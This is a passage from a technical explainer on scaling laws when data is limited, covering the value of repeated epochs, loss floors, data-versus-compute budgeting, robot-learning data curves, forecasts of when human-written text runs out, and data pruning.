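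Chai and Xiong found that repeated text keeps more of its value when there is more training text per parameter, while Qin and colleagues found the opposite. The difference probably comes from how they estimated that value. Qin and colleagues inverted a fitted loss formula, which magnifies small errors in the loss, just as it does when estimating data requirements. When Chai and Xiong inverted a fitted formula on their own runs, the trend disappeared. The effective-data formula also can't describe runs in which repetition made the model worse than a single epoch would have. This happened in about a quarter of Chai and Xiong's repeated runs that had a single-epoch run for comparison.

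Other results conflict because the studies held different things fixed. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, at 2.5 tokens per parameter, the best number on web text stayed near 4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A team that plans to scale up its model without new data should therefore expect to train for fewer epochs.

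The kind of text and the order of the repeats also matter. After 12 epochs at the same 2.5 tokens per parameter, models trained on web text were still better than after one epoch, but models trained on code were clearly worse. Chai and Xiong link this to code's lower entropy, or greater predictability. Repeating each portion of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the repeats across epochs.

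The best number of epochs depends on the training method. On 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues reached their lowest losses at roughly 20 to 60 epochs, with models of about 140 to 420 million parameters. Chai and Xiong's fit would put the best number for such models at two to four. They used a different optimiser and no weight decay, so a team has to find its own best number with a few runs.

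### The best loss a fixed dataset allows

Instead of pricing single repeats, a team can ask how low the loss can go on a fixed dataset if computing power is free. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied this with 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, too many epochs or too many parameters raised the loss, contrary to the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. They then searched for the best weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs at each of four model sizes. The best weight decay reached 3.2 for the largest models, about 30 times the usual value, and the best number of epochs was 8 or 16. With these settings, the loss fell steadily with model size up to 1.4 billion parameters:

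L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions

This seems to contradict Chai and Xiong, who found that a fixed pool of text limits the useful size of a model. For 500 million tokens, their fit puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and more computing beyond that raises the loss. They note that this limit depends on the training method. In practice the two results differ less than they seem to, because in Kim and colleagues' formula the loss at 1.4 billion parameters is only 0.035 above its floor, so even an infinitely large model would gain almost nothing.

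Kim and colleagues got below this floor with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. The estimated floor for a large ensemble of 300-million-parameter models was 3.34, or 3.27 after they tuned the settings for the ensemble. When they let both the number and the size of the models grow, the predicted limit was a loss that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach. For a dataset of 200 million tokens, that is equivalent to collecting another 830 million. This figure describes a limit that no one can reach in practice. Each floor also comes from fitting a three-constant curve to a handful of points, although the floors for single models moved by at most 0.02 between seeds.

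Xu and colleagues mapped the best attainable loss across five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of unique text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. They tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs separately for each of the 20 combinations, so T drops out of the formula:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/D^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The Chinchilla law adds a model-size term and a data term, so it predicts that going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. Xu and colleagues found that larger models gain more, because small models can't use much of the extra text. This formula doesn't simply add the two terms, and its constant ρ sets how sharply a model switches from being limited by its size to being limited by data.

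When they fitted the formulas to the three smaller amounts of text and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens, their formula had a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law and 0.033 for the effective-data formula. It also fitted the runs of Kim and colleagues best. For an infinitely large model, it reduces to 0.306 + 2.249·D^(−0.125), with D in billions of tokens. Doubling the data from 100 to 200 million tokens would then lower the loss by 0.25, and doubling it again would lower it by 0.23. The floor of 0.306 comes from data sizes that span only a factor of four, so it is weak evidence of where the loss would really stop falling.

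A fine-tuning study supports the idea that the amount of unique data limits how far validation loss can fall. In *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, Fu and Zhan (2026) adapted pre-trained models to match search queries with relevant passages, using 5,000 to 320,000 labelled pairs. They trained each model until its validation loss began to rise and recorded the minimum. Changing the learning rate by a factor of 16 changed how soon a model reached its minimum but hardly changed the minimum. Across 35 combinations of model size (N) and number of labelled pairs (D), the minimum followed 100/(N^0.16·D^0.21), so doubling the pairs lowered it by about 14 percent and doubling the model size by about 10 percent. Per unit of computing, a larger model was about 1.5 times as effective as more pairs, but this comparison ignores the cost of labelling.

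### Repeats in other kinds of training

The language models described so far predict the next token from the ones before it, so they get the same prediction tasks in every epoch. A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, and each epoch hides different ones. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. On 100 million tokens, the next-token models reached their lowest loss after 50 epochs and the diffusion models after 500. The fitted saturation constant for diffusion was about 500, compared with the 15 of Muennighoff and colleagues. The fresh masks probably work like the fresh noise that may explain why repeating data did so little harm in the driving-video experiment. However, earlier studies found that diffusion models need up to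 16 times as much computing power to match next-token models when no data is repeated.

Xu and colleagues show that much of this advantage came from weak regularisation. Prabhudesai and colleagues had used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. With 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens, Xu and colleagues reproduced the gap, with a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for next-token prediction. With much stronger weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for next-token prediction. The diffusion loss is only an upper bound on the true loss, so the two are about equal. Random masking still helped a little on top of strong weight decay. Adding a second loss on partly masked text to ordinary next-token training helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

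The value of repeats also changes when only part of the network is active. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) kept a fixed share of the parameters at zero and changed which ones during training. With half the parameters at zero, the saturation constant rose from 4.4 to 6.9.

The next table uses the effective-data formula to compare the fitted constants. The last two columns are multiples of the unique data.

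| Source of the fit | Training method | R | Effective data after 16 epochs | Limit of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | next-token prediction | 15 | 10.5 | 16 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | next-token, weight decay 0.1 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | next-token, weight decay 1.0 | 14.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | next-token, all parameters active | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
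| Wu and colleagues | next-token, half the parameters at zero | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | masked diffusion | 500 | 15.8 | 501 |

Only rows from the same study are directly comparable. Muennighoff et al. and Wu et al. both used ordinary next-token training on the same text collection, yet their constants differ by more than a factor of three. A team that borrows one of these constants could therefore badly misjudge when repeating data will stop helping.

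### Dividing a budget between data and computing

Bryant and Liu turn their loss formula, which separates N, D and T, into a rule for spending money. Let p_D be the price of one new sample and p_C the price of one arithmetic operation. Training takes about k·N·T operations, where k depends on the type of network, so the total cost is p_D·D + p_C·k·N·T. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when the last dollar lowers it equally on every resource:

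(∂L/∂D)/p_D = (∂L/∂T)/(p_C·k·N) = (∂L/∂N)/(p_C·k·T)

Each fraction is the change in loss from one more unit of a resource, divided by that unit's price. If one fraction is larger in absolute value than the others, moving money to that resource lowers the loss without increasing total spending.

Rearranging the first equality shows that, at the best split, the ratio of data spending to computing spending equals the ratio of the loss reduction from 1 percent more unique samples to the loss reduction from 1 percent more training. If 1 percent more samples lowers the loss three times as much as 1 percent more training, data should get three times as much money as computing.

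Bryant and Liu illustrate the rule with a language model and a fixed budget. They express the price of a token as the number of arithmetic operations that the same money would buy:

| Kind of data | Operations per token | Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs | Loss | Share of budget spent on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 2.14 | 0% |
| Web text | 10^10 | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 2.14 | 12% |
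| Licensed text | 10^12 | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 2.30 | 63% |
| Expert or simulated data | 10^13 | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 2.66 | 86% |

As data gets more expensive, the best plan is to buy less of it, repeat it more and train a smaller model, but a growing share of the money still goes to data.

The percentages are not forecasts, because Bryant and Liu did not fit the constants of the overfitting term to any runs. They chose them for illustration, so that the term would matter at this scale. The exponents for model size and training length do come from the original Chinchilla fit. The epoch counts are the least realistic part, because the formula assumes that a repeated token reduces the loss from too little training as much as a fresh one does, however often the model has seen it. Other studies of next-token models found that the loss stops improving after somewhere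 between 4 and 60 epochs, far fewer than 1,250. If the value of repeats leveled off in the formula, the best plan for expensive data would have fewer epochs and probably more unique samples.

A team can apply the rule to its own model with the one-at-a-time test runs described earlier. For the photo classifier, doubling the 6,300 unique photos lowered the loss by 0.62, while doubling the training length lowered it by 0.02. If a labelled photo cost 10 cents, the new photos would cost $630, or about $10 for each 0.01 of loss. Doubling the training length is better value only if it costs less than about $20. Even then it can't replace the photos, because the next doubling of training would lower the loss by less than 0.02. For the story model, the two doublings lowered the loss equally, so the team should do the cheaper one first and then measure again.

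The rule covers a single training run. A team can reuse new samples to train later models, but it has to pay for extra epochs in every run. A team that expects to retrain often should therefore spread the price of the data over several runs, which makes buying more data worthwhile sooner.

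## Two applications: robot demonstrations and text for language models

Robot makers can always pay people to record more demonstrations, so they have to decide how many hours are worth the money. Language-model developers get most of their text cheaply, but people have written a limited amount. Both use scaling curves to plan, and their plans depend on parts of the curve that nobody has measured.

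### Human video for robot hands

A robot can learn a task by imitating recorded demonstrations. Usually a person steers the robot by remote control while it records its camera images and movements, which requires an operator and a robot for every hour of data. A cheaper way is to film people at work with head-mounted cameras and convert their hand movements into commands for a robot hand.

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how validation loss changes with dataset size in *EgoScale*, using 20,854 hours of video. Their model receives camera images and a written instruction and predicts the next stretch of wrist and finger movements. They trained it on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and recorded the lowest validation loss at each size. The loss is the mean squared error between predicted and recorded movements in 2,000 held-out episodes. With 1,000 or 2,000 hours, the loss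 fell and then levelled off or rose, so these runs were limited by the amount of data rather than the amount of training.

The five losses fit a log-linear curve with an R² of 0.9983:

L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln D

The researchers then trained each model further on robot demonstrations and tested it on a real robot. The average task-completion score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

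The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula can't be right in that unit. At 20,000 hours, ln D is 9.9 and the predicted loss is −0.006, but a squared error can't be negative. Rounding doesn't explain this, because even the most favourable constants that round to 0.024 and 0.003 give a negative loss. With D in thousands of hours, the loss falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, which makes sense. Changing the unit of D changes only the first constant, so the formula for D in hours would be about 0.045 − 0.003·ln D.

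The corrected line reaches zero when ln D is 8, at about 3 million hours. This estimate is very uncertain because the published constants have only one or two significant digits, and values that round to them put the zero anywhere between 0.8 and 18 million hours. The real loss can't reach zero with any amount of data, because two people who see the same cup reach for it differently and the software that estimates hand positions from video makes errors.

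### Whether returns diminish

Zheng and colleagues write that they see "no evidence of diminishing returns" in the range they measured. Each doubling of the data does lower the loss by the same 0.0021, but each added hour lowers it by less than the one before, and teams pay for hours. The next table gives the corrected formula's values at the five measured sizes and three larger ones. The last column gives the values of a power law without a floor, L = 0.0243·D^(−0.156), fitted to the line's values at the five measured sizes.

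| Hours of video | Loss, log-linear | Loss removed per extra 1,000 hours since the row above | Loss, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0240 | | 0.0243 |
| 2,000 | 0.0219 | 0.0021 | 0.0218 |
| 4,000 | 0.0198 | 0.0010 | 0.0196 |
| 10,000 | 0.0171 | 0.0005 | 0.0170 |
| 20,000 | 0.0150 | 0.0002 | 0.0152 |
| 40,000 | 0.0129 | 0.0001 | 0.0137 |
| 200,000 | 0.0081 | 0.00003 | 0.0106 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0033 | 0.000006 | 0.0083 |

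Each hour of video added between 10,000 and 20,000 hours lowered the validation loss by a tenth as much, on average, as each hour added between 1,000 and 2,000. If an hour of video cost $20, the doubling from 20,000 to 40,000 hours would cost $400,000 and the next doubling $800,000, for the same reduction in loss. The data needed grows exponentially as the target loss falls. Halving the loss from 0.0150 to 0.0075 would take about 245,000 hours, and halving it again would take about 850,000.

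Even this may be optimistic. The power law stays within 1.4 percent of the line at all five measured sizes, with an R² of 0.995, so we could hardly distinguish the two from a few noisy runs. But under the power law, reaching a loss of 0.0075 would take about 1.8 million hours, over seven times as many as under the line. Under a curve with a floor, it would take even more. Zheng and colleagues do not extrapolate beyond 20,000 hours, although they suggest substantial room for further gains.

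The curve could be too flat at the largest dataset sizes. With 10,000 and 20,000 hours of data, the loss was still falling when training ended, so longer runs might have reached lower losses. The standard recipe trains on 8,192 examples per step for 100,000 steps, or 819 million examples. The full dataset has about 2.25 billion video frames, so if every frame can start an example, training ends before one full pass. The unused frames matter less because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The researchers also name larger models, together with more data, as a way to improve results further.

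The completion score also has a maximum, which is 1. It rose by 0.41 over 4.3 doublings of the dataset, or about 0.095 per doubling. At that rate it would reach 1 at roughly 166,000 hours, where the line still predicts a loss of 0.0087. The score must therefore level off eventually, even if the loss continues to follow the line.

### The same shape with stereo cameras

Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Motus2*, repeated the measurement with stereo video, which records two views at once and so carries information about depth. They used nested subsets of 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, kept the mix of sources the same in each, and scored all models on the same held-out recordings. The result was also log-linear:

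L = 0.101 − 0.005·ln D

With D in hours, the loss falls from 0.063 to 0.051 over the measured range, and each doubling removes 0.0035. The loss would reach zero at about 590 million hours, roughly 200 times as many as for EgoScale. The two studies measure loss on different scales, so their values can't be compared directly, but the gap between the two zero points is a good reason not to base plans on either. The fit also uses only four points to estimate two constants, and those points span only a factor of ten in dataset size.

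The hours in this formula are raw recording time, before Bi and colleagues removed poor footage and cut the rest into segments, so the model trained on fewer hours. Raw hours are the right unit for a team that pays for recording time, as long as it discards about the same share of its new footage. If a new supplier delivers worse video, the same number of raw hours will lower the loss by less.

The scaling experiment measured prediction error, not success on a robot. A separate comparison tested how much the human video helped on five real tasks. A model that started from a general video generator and then trained on robot demonstrations failed all 20 attempts at each task. With pretraining on human video before the demonstrations, the average success rate was 51 percent. A further training stage on just over 100 hours of robot recordings and matched human recordings raised the average to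 84 percent. These hours cost more to collect, but they were a tiny addition to a corpus of about 130,000 hours.

### A company's power law

The largest dataset belongs to Generalist, a robotics company. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, an announcement from November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. It took models pretrained on different amounts of this data, trained each further on a fixed set of demonstrations for a task, and fitted the error on that task:

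L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

D is the number of recorded action trajectories in the pretraining data, and α corresponds to β in the standard curve. The formula has no term for irreducible error. Generalist uses it to predict the error on handling clothes after pretraining on 1 billion trajectories, and tells customers how much more data it would take to reach a given error.

Like the two log-linear curves, this one predicts that enough data can bring the error down to any level above zero. Its estimates are more cautious because each doubling of the data removes less loss than the one before. But as in the earlier invented example, such a curve can fit the measured points well and still badly underestimate the data needed. The loss is likely to have a floor here because the demonstrations for the task itself stay fixed while the pretraining data grows, and no amount of pretraining data can supply every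 detail of one customer's clothes rack.

According to the announcement, models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in pretraining, while models with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving. A learning curve from the small models alone would therefore understate the value of more data for the larger ones.

By April 2026 the dataset had passed 500,000 hours, and Generalist announced a successor, GEN-1. It averaged 99 percent success on a set of simple tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64 percent for GEN-0 and 19 percent for a model without pretraining. Each task took about one hour of robot data. The company says other tasks did not reach 99 percent. The increase from 64 to 99 percent can't be used as a point on a data curve, because Generalist also changed the pretraining method, added learning from the robot's own attempts and used more computing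 power.

Generalist announced a third model in August. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model's prediction error was still falling after more than eight months of pretraining, and that the company does not yet see where the trend will level off. This is a training curve, and both the model and the data changed along the way, so it can't show how much another 100,000 hours of data would help. All these results are Generalist's reports on its own product, and its announcements leave out most of what another team would need to repeat the fits.

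### Which hours count

Measuring D in hours assumes that new hours of data are like the old ones. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, tested what happens when they are not. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot. The two main tasks were pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. Every trial used places or objects that the model had not seen in training, and testers scored it from 0 to 1 without knowing which model controlled the robot.

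The researchers varied the number of places, the number of objects and the number of demonstrations separately. The distance from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law with the number of places or objects, from 1 to 32:

| What they increased | Exponent, pouring | Exponent, mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, all in one place | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Places, all with one object | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Places, each with its own object | 0.58 | 0.68 |

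More demonstrations of the same situations soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 places, each with its own object, the score levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place. Suppose a team has 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places and can record another 1,600. Recording them in 32 new places with new objects should cut the remaining error by about a third, according to the fitted curves, while recording them in the same places should bring almost no gain.

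Using several objects in each place helped only when there were few places. With one place, going from one object to four raised the pouring score from 0.14 to 0.36. With 16 places, the same change left the score almost unchanged, at 0.74 and 0.73. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend using as many places as possible, with one object and about 50 demonstrations in each. They followed this plan for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robot succeeded in about 90 percent of trials in new places.

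Lin and colleagues also used the fitted curves to estimate how much data a target score requires. For the mouse task, the fitted error is 1.263·M^(−0.683), where M is the number of places with their own objects. A score of 0.99 leaves an error of 0.01, so M = (1.263/0.01)^(1/0.683), or about 1,190 places. The same calculation for pouring gives about 3,200. At 50 demonstrations per place, that is about 60,000 and 160,000 demonstrations. They did not test these predictions, and the mouse figure is 37 times their largest run. They also left an error floor out of the fit because six points were too few to estimate one. If dim light or an oddly shaped mouse causes an error of even 0.01 that more data can't remove, the target is out of reach.

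EgoScale's main recordings cover 9,869 scenes, with about two hours per scene, so its curve describes hours recorded in many different places. A company that films the same 50 kitchens for another 20,000 hours should expect less improvement than the curve predicts.

Hours also differ in what people record. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, a paper from December, pretrained a model on 7,831 hours of first-person human video with different amounts of information about the movements. They tested each version on four real tasks with 20 trials each:

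| Information from the human video | Average progress score | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| None (robot and simulated data only) | 69.4% | 50.0% |
| Video only | 70.5% | 52.5% |
| Video and arm movements | 76.8% | 56.3% |
| Video, arm and finger movements | 87.5% | 65.0% |

Video alone added about one point to the progress score, while the same hours with movement labels added 18. The success rates come from 80 trials per row, so each has a standard error of about 5 points, and the smaller differences may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the first and last rows. Ma and colleagues also trained on a quarter, half and three quarters of the labelled hours, with the same number of training steps, and both scores rose with each increase in data.

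Two data sources can differ far more than this. In the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, Pei (2026) describes the Liber-0 project, in which 10,000 hours of data from sensor gloves gave better results than 2 million hours of web video. In another project, DexWild, a 5:1 mix of human to robot data did worse than a 2:1 mix. Pei concludes that the value of human data depends on how closely it matches the robot's body, camera view and contact with objects.

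Generalist reports that data quality and diversity matter more than volume. The company compared eight pretraining datasets from three partners and found that prediction errors on a group of dexterous tasks differed by up to 4.6 percent. The highest error came from a combination of two datasets that each did better alone. On a second measure, of how plausible the model's movements would be for a person, the combination beat both. The company does not say how large each dataset was, so the comparison can't separate volume from quality. On a curve like EgoScale's, lowering the loss by 4.6 percent takes about a quarter more hours of data.

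A team can handle these differences by estimating a separate curve for each source. For each candidate, it trains a model on the same base data plus, say, 1,000 extra hours from that source, then compares the models' losses on held-out recordings of the work the robot will do. It can then choose a source based more on the price per unit of loss reduction than on the price per hour.

### Whether a lower loss makes a better robot

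Loss is quick to measure and robot trials are slow, so these curves are useful only to the extent that loss predicts success. Zheng and colleagues found that validation loss closely tracked task completion across their five dataset sizes. Lin and colleagues found a similarly close relationship when they increased places and objects together for the pouring task, with a correlation of −0.98 between error and score. When they increased only the objects, the correlation was weaker, at −0.73, and the prediction error rose at 16 objects.

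Validation error matched real-world performance less well when the training method changed. A version of the pouring model in which training adjusted only a small set of added parameters had a lower validation error than the version with full training (0.0049 versus 0.0060), but it scored worse in real trials (0.72 versus 0.90). Lin and colleagues use validation error mainly to catch models with obvious problems.

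A team can use a loss curve to choose between dataset sizes for one model and one training method. Before spending money based on the forecast, it should check how loss relates to success at two or more dataset sizes. If the team changes the training method between rounds, it has to measure that relationship again.

### How much human text exists

Language-model developers have a different problem, because the data they need may not exist. In *Will we run out of data?* (June 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated the stock of public, human-written text good enough for training at about 300 trillion tokens. Their 90 percent interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate includes an allowance for training on the same text several times.

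Villalobos and colleagues combined two forecasts to estimate when language models will use all the available text. One extends the historical growth of training datasets, and the other derives dataset size from the expected growth in computing power. The combined forecast has an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032.

Training a language model takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training N parameters on T tokens takes about C = 6·N·T operations. With the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, N = T/20 and C = 0.3·T². A run with 10^26 operations would then use about 18 trillion tokens. A run with 5 × 10^28 operations, the largest that Villalobos and colleagues think the stock of text can support, would use about 400 trillion, close to their estimate of the stock. Because C grows with the square of T, a hundredfold increase in computing requires only ten times as much text.

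Developers often depart from the rule. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so a company with many users may prefer it. Villalobos and colleagues call this overtraining and say that Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters was overtrained by a factor of 10. The stock of text would last until 2027 if developers overtrained by a factor of 5, but only until 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100, so the date depends on business decisions as well as on the amount of text.

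### How the forecasts have fared

In 2022, Epoch had forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024, but by that year the same researchers had moved the date to about 2028. Their 2022 estimate counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, half of them from sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than such sources, so the researchers multiplied the estimate by 5. They multiplied it by another 2 to 5 because other experiments showed that models can train on the same text several times.

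In April 2024, Semafor reported that Stanford University's annual AI Index, which used figures from Epoch's 2022 forecast, projected that companies would run out of text within months. Epoch had already revised that forecast and thought public text would last another five or six years.

Such a large error in the estimated stock moved the date by only a few years because datasets were growing so fast. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor that training datasets were growing by 200 percent a year, or tripling. At that rate, a stock 10 times as large lasts 2.1 years longer, and one 25 times as large lasts 2.9 years longer. The interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens also corresponds to only about two years of growth. A slowdown in dataset growth would change the date more than a better count of web pages would.

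Epoch's allowance for repeated text may be too high. It comes from experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues later estimated that repeats are worth less for larger models. Without any allowance, the stock would be 2 to 5 times smaller and, at the same growth rate, would run out about 8 to 18 months sooner.

The 2024 forecast can't be scored yet, because its interval has only just begun. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a comment on an internet forum, gives an informal estimate that is consistent with it. Its author thinks that text is running short but that models trained with the computing power of 2024 should have more than enough. The author expects models with 100 to 400 times as much computing power as the best deployed ones in 2029 to 2031. By the rule above, those would need 10 to 20 times as much text, so a developer that uses 15 to 30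 trillion tokens now would need the entire stock.

### What one more doubling of text would buy

Suppose a developer has trained on 150 trillion tokens, half of Epoch's estimated stock, and could get the other half. The next table shows what the second half would add under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues and under the Chinchilla law with its original and corrected constants. Both Chinchilla calculations assume an infinitely large model, so the loss varies only with the amount of data.

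| Law | Exponent on data | Loss at 150 trillion tokens | Loss at 300 trillion tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | 0.908 | 0.850 | 0.058 |
| Chinchilla, original | 0.28 | 1.734 | 1.726 | 0.008 |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 0.37 | 1.831 | 1.828 | 0.003 |

The laws' predictions differ by a factor of about 19 on the gain from doubling a dataset from half of all usable human text to all of it. The law with the lowest exponent predicts the largest gain because it has no floor on the loss. In the Chinchilla laws, the doubling can shrink only the data term, which by then is 1 to 3 percent of the loss. With a steeper exponent, a developer has already gained most of the benefit of more data before the doubling.

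All three laws extrapolate far beyond their data. Kaplan and colleagues' largest dataset had 23 billion tokens, about 1/13,000 of the stock. Their predicted loss of 0.85 is also far below both Chinchilla floors, 1.69 and 1.82. The studies used different texts and tokens, so the floors don't transfer exactly, but a loss that low is hard to believe. The laws also assume a fixed training method, and pretraining loss has recently fallen faster than they predict.

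At this scale, every improvement in loss is small, including the reduction of 0.003. With the corrected constants, a model with 15 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens has a size term of 0.0126 and a data term of 0.0106. Doubling the text would lower the loss by 0.0024, and doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.0027. The laws predict loss and not what a model can do, so we can't use them to determine whether such differences matter to users.

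After the text ran out, a developer could keep the 300 trillion tokens and make the model larger. At best, this would remove the whole size term and leave a reducible loss of 0.0106, after which the loss would stop falling without new data or better methods. If text were unlimited, a developer that increased parameters and tokens together would need about 80 times as much computing to reach the same loss. Villalobos and colleagues separately calculate a similar factor of about 100.

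Waiting for people to write more would not help much. According to Sevilla, the amount of data on the internet grows by about 7 percent a year, so it doubles in about ten years, while training datasets that triple every year double in under eight months. Villalobos and colleagues also doubt that developers will use private messages at scale, because doing so raises legal problems and competing companies hold the messages. They expect AI-generated text, other kinds of data such as images and video, and more efficient training to make up for the shortage of human-written text. They also expect developers to spend much more on data than they did in 2024, when nearly all the money went to computing.

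## Data selection and training methods that change the curve

The forecasts so far assume that new samples resemble the old ones, that the team picks them at random, and that the training method stays the same. Changing any of these changes the curve. The team can keep its measured exponent if only B changes, but if the exponent or the floor changes too, the old runs predict the value of new data poorly.

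### Keeping only the most informative samples

A random new sample often repeats what the model has already learned. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argued that much of this redundancy can be avoided by data pruning, which means ranking samples by how informative they are and training only on the most informative. In theory, the loss can then fall exponentially with the number of samples kept, as the error does for the learner described earlier that chooses its own samples.

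For example, suppose a machine part works below some cut-off temperature between 0 and 100 degrees and fails above it, and each sample is a temperature labelled "works" or "fails". With D random samples, the cut-off lies between the hottest working sample and the coolest failing one. This gap is about 200/D degrees wide, so halving it takes twice as many samples, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. If we instead start with a pool of 1,000 unlabelled temperatures, we can label the middle one, then the middle one of the half that still contains the cut-off, and so on. Each label halves the gap. After about ten labels, the cut-off lies between two neighbouring temperatures in the pool, so labelling the other 990 would not narrow the gap further.

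To keep halving the gap, the team needs a larger pool. A pool of a thousand temperatures is enough for 10 useful labels, a million for 20, and a billion for 30. The error falls exponentially with the number of labels only if the pool also grows exponentially, so the share of the pool that the team keeps shrinks from 1 percent to 0.002 percent to 0.000003 percent.

Sorscher and colleagues derived a similar result for a simple linear classifier, ranking samples by their distance from the boundary between the classes. *How much data do you need?* (Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj, 2024) explains that the loss falls exponentially only if the pruned fraction grows with the size of the initial dataset. With a fixed fraction, the loss still follows a power law. If the team always keeps half of its pool, and that half trains the model as well as the whole pool would, D kept samples give the same loss as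 2D random ones. The loss is then E + B·(2D)^(−β), so the exponent stays the same and B is multiplied by 2^(−β).

The ranking also has to favour samples near the true cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 42.5 degrees but the ranking favours samples close to 42.0. After heavy pruning, all the kept samples lie between 41.7 and 42.3 degrees and have the label "works". The model learns only that the cut-off is higher than 42.3, and more samples from the same narrow range would not help.

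Which samples are informative depends on the size of the pool. In the theory, a team with plenty of data should keep the hard samples near the decision boundary, while a team with little data should keep the easy ones, because its model has not yet learned roughly where the boundary lies.

### Tests of data pruning

Sorscher and colleagues trained image classifiers on pruned versions of three datasets, including ImageNet, and the classifiers' error fell faster than a power law as the dataset grew. They also devised a way to rank images without labels. A pre-trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, an algorithm groups similar images into clusters, and images far from the centre of their cluster count as hard. With this ranking they could discard 20 percent of ImageNet without losing accuracy, so each kept image was as useful as about 1.25 random ones. That would save a team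 about 256,000 labels, only a fifth of its labelling budget, and the team would still need to collect every image to rank them.

The exponential curve requires much heavier pruning, but later work found that most methods for ranking samples fail at that level. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, studied methods that score each sample and keep the highest-scoring ones. Random selection beat most of these methods when they kept 30 percent of the data or less. Adding some randomly chosen samples to the selected ones improved the results.

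Pruning has worked better on web text, where many samples are low quality. Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023), in *When Less Is More*, ranked text by how well another language model predicted it. Models trained on as little as 30 percent of the text did better than models trained on all of it. This gain was measured on one pool, so it is weak evidence about the shape of the curve for larger pools.

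The best share of the data to keep also depends on how long the team trains. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found that a small set of high-quality image–text pairs quickly becomes less useful as a model trains on it repeatedly, so with enough computing power, a larger set that includes lower-quality pairs is better.

Whether pruning saves money depends on which step is expensive. If a raw photo costs 1 cent and a label costs $1, labelling only the better half of the photos costs $1.02 per labelled photo, and with a perfect ranking each one is worth up to two random photos. For robot demonstrations, nearly all the cost is in the recording, so discarding half of them doubles the cost of each one kept, which cancels the gain.

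Pruning can also distort a measured learning curve. If a team ranks one pool and trains on the best 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 samples, each step adds less informative samples than the last. The curve then looks flatter than it would for random samples and understates what a new random batch would add. The team can avoid this by drawing random pools of different sizes and pruning the same fraction of each.

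### The mix of classes

Another limitation of random subsets is that they all contain nearly the same proportion of each class, so a team can't use their curve to decide whether to collect more photos of cats or of ships. Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj therefore trained image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10 with deliberately different class mixes. They used nine dataset sizes from 5,000 to 45,000 photos, with 30 mixes at each size for fitting and 15 more for validation, for 405 training runs in total.

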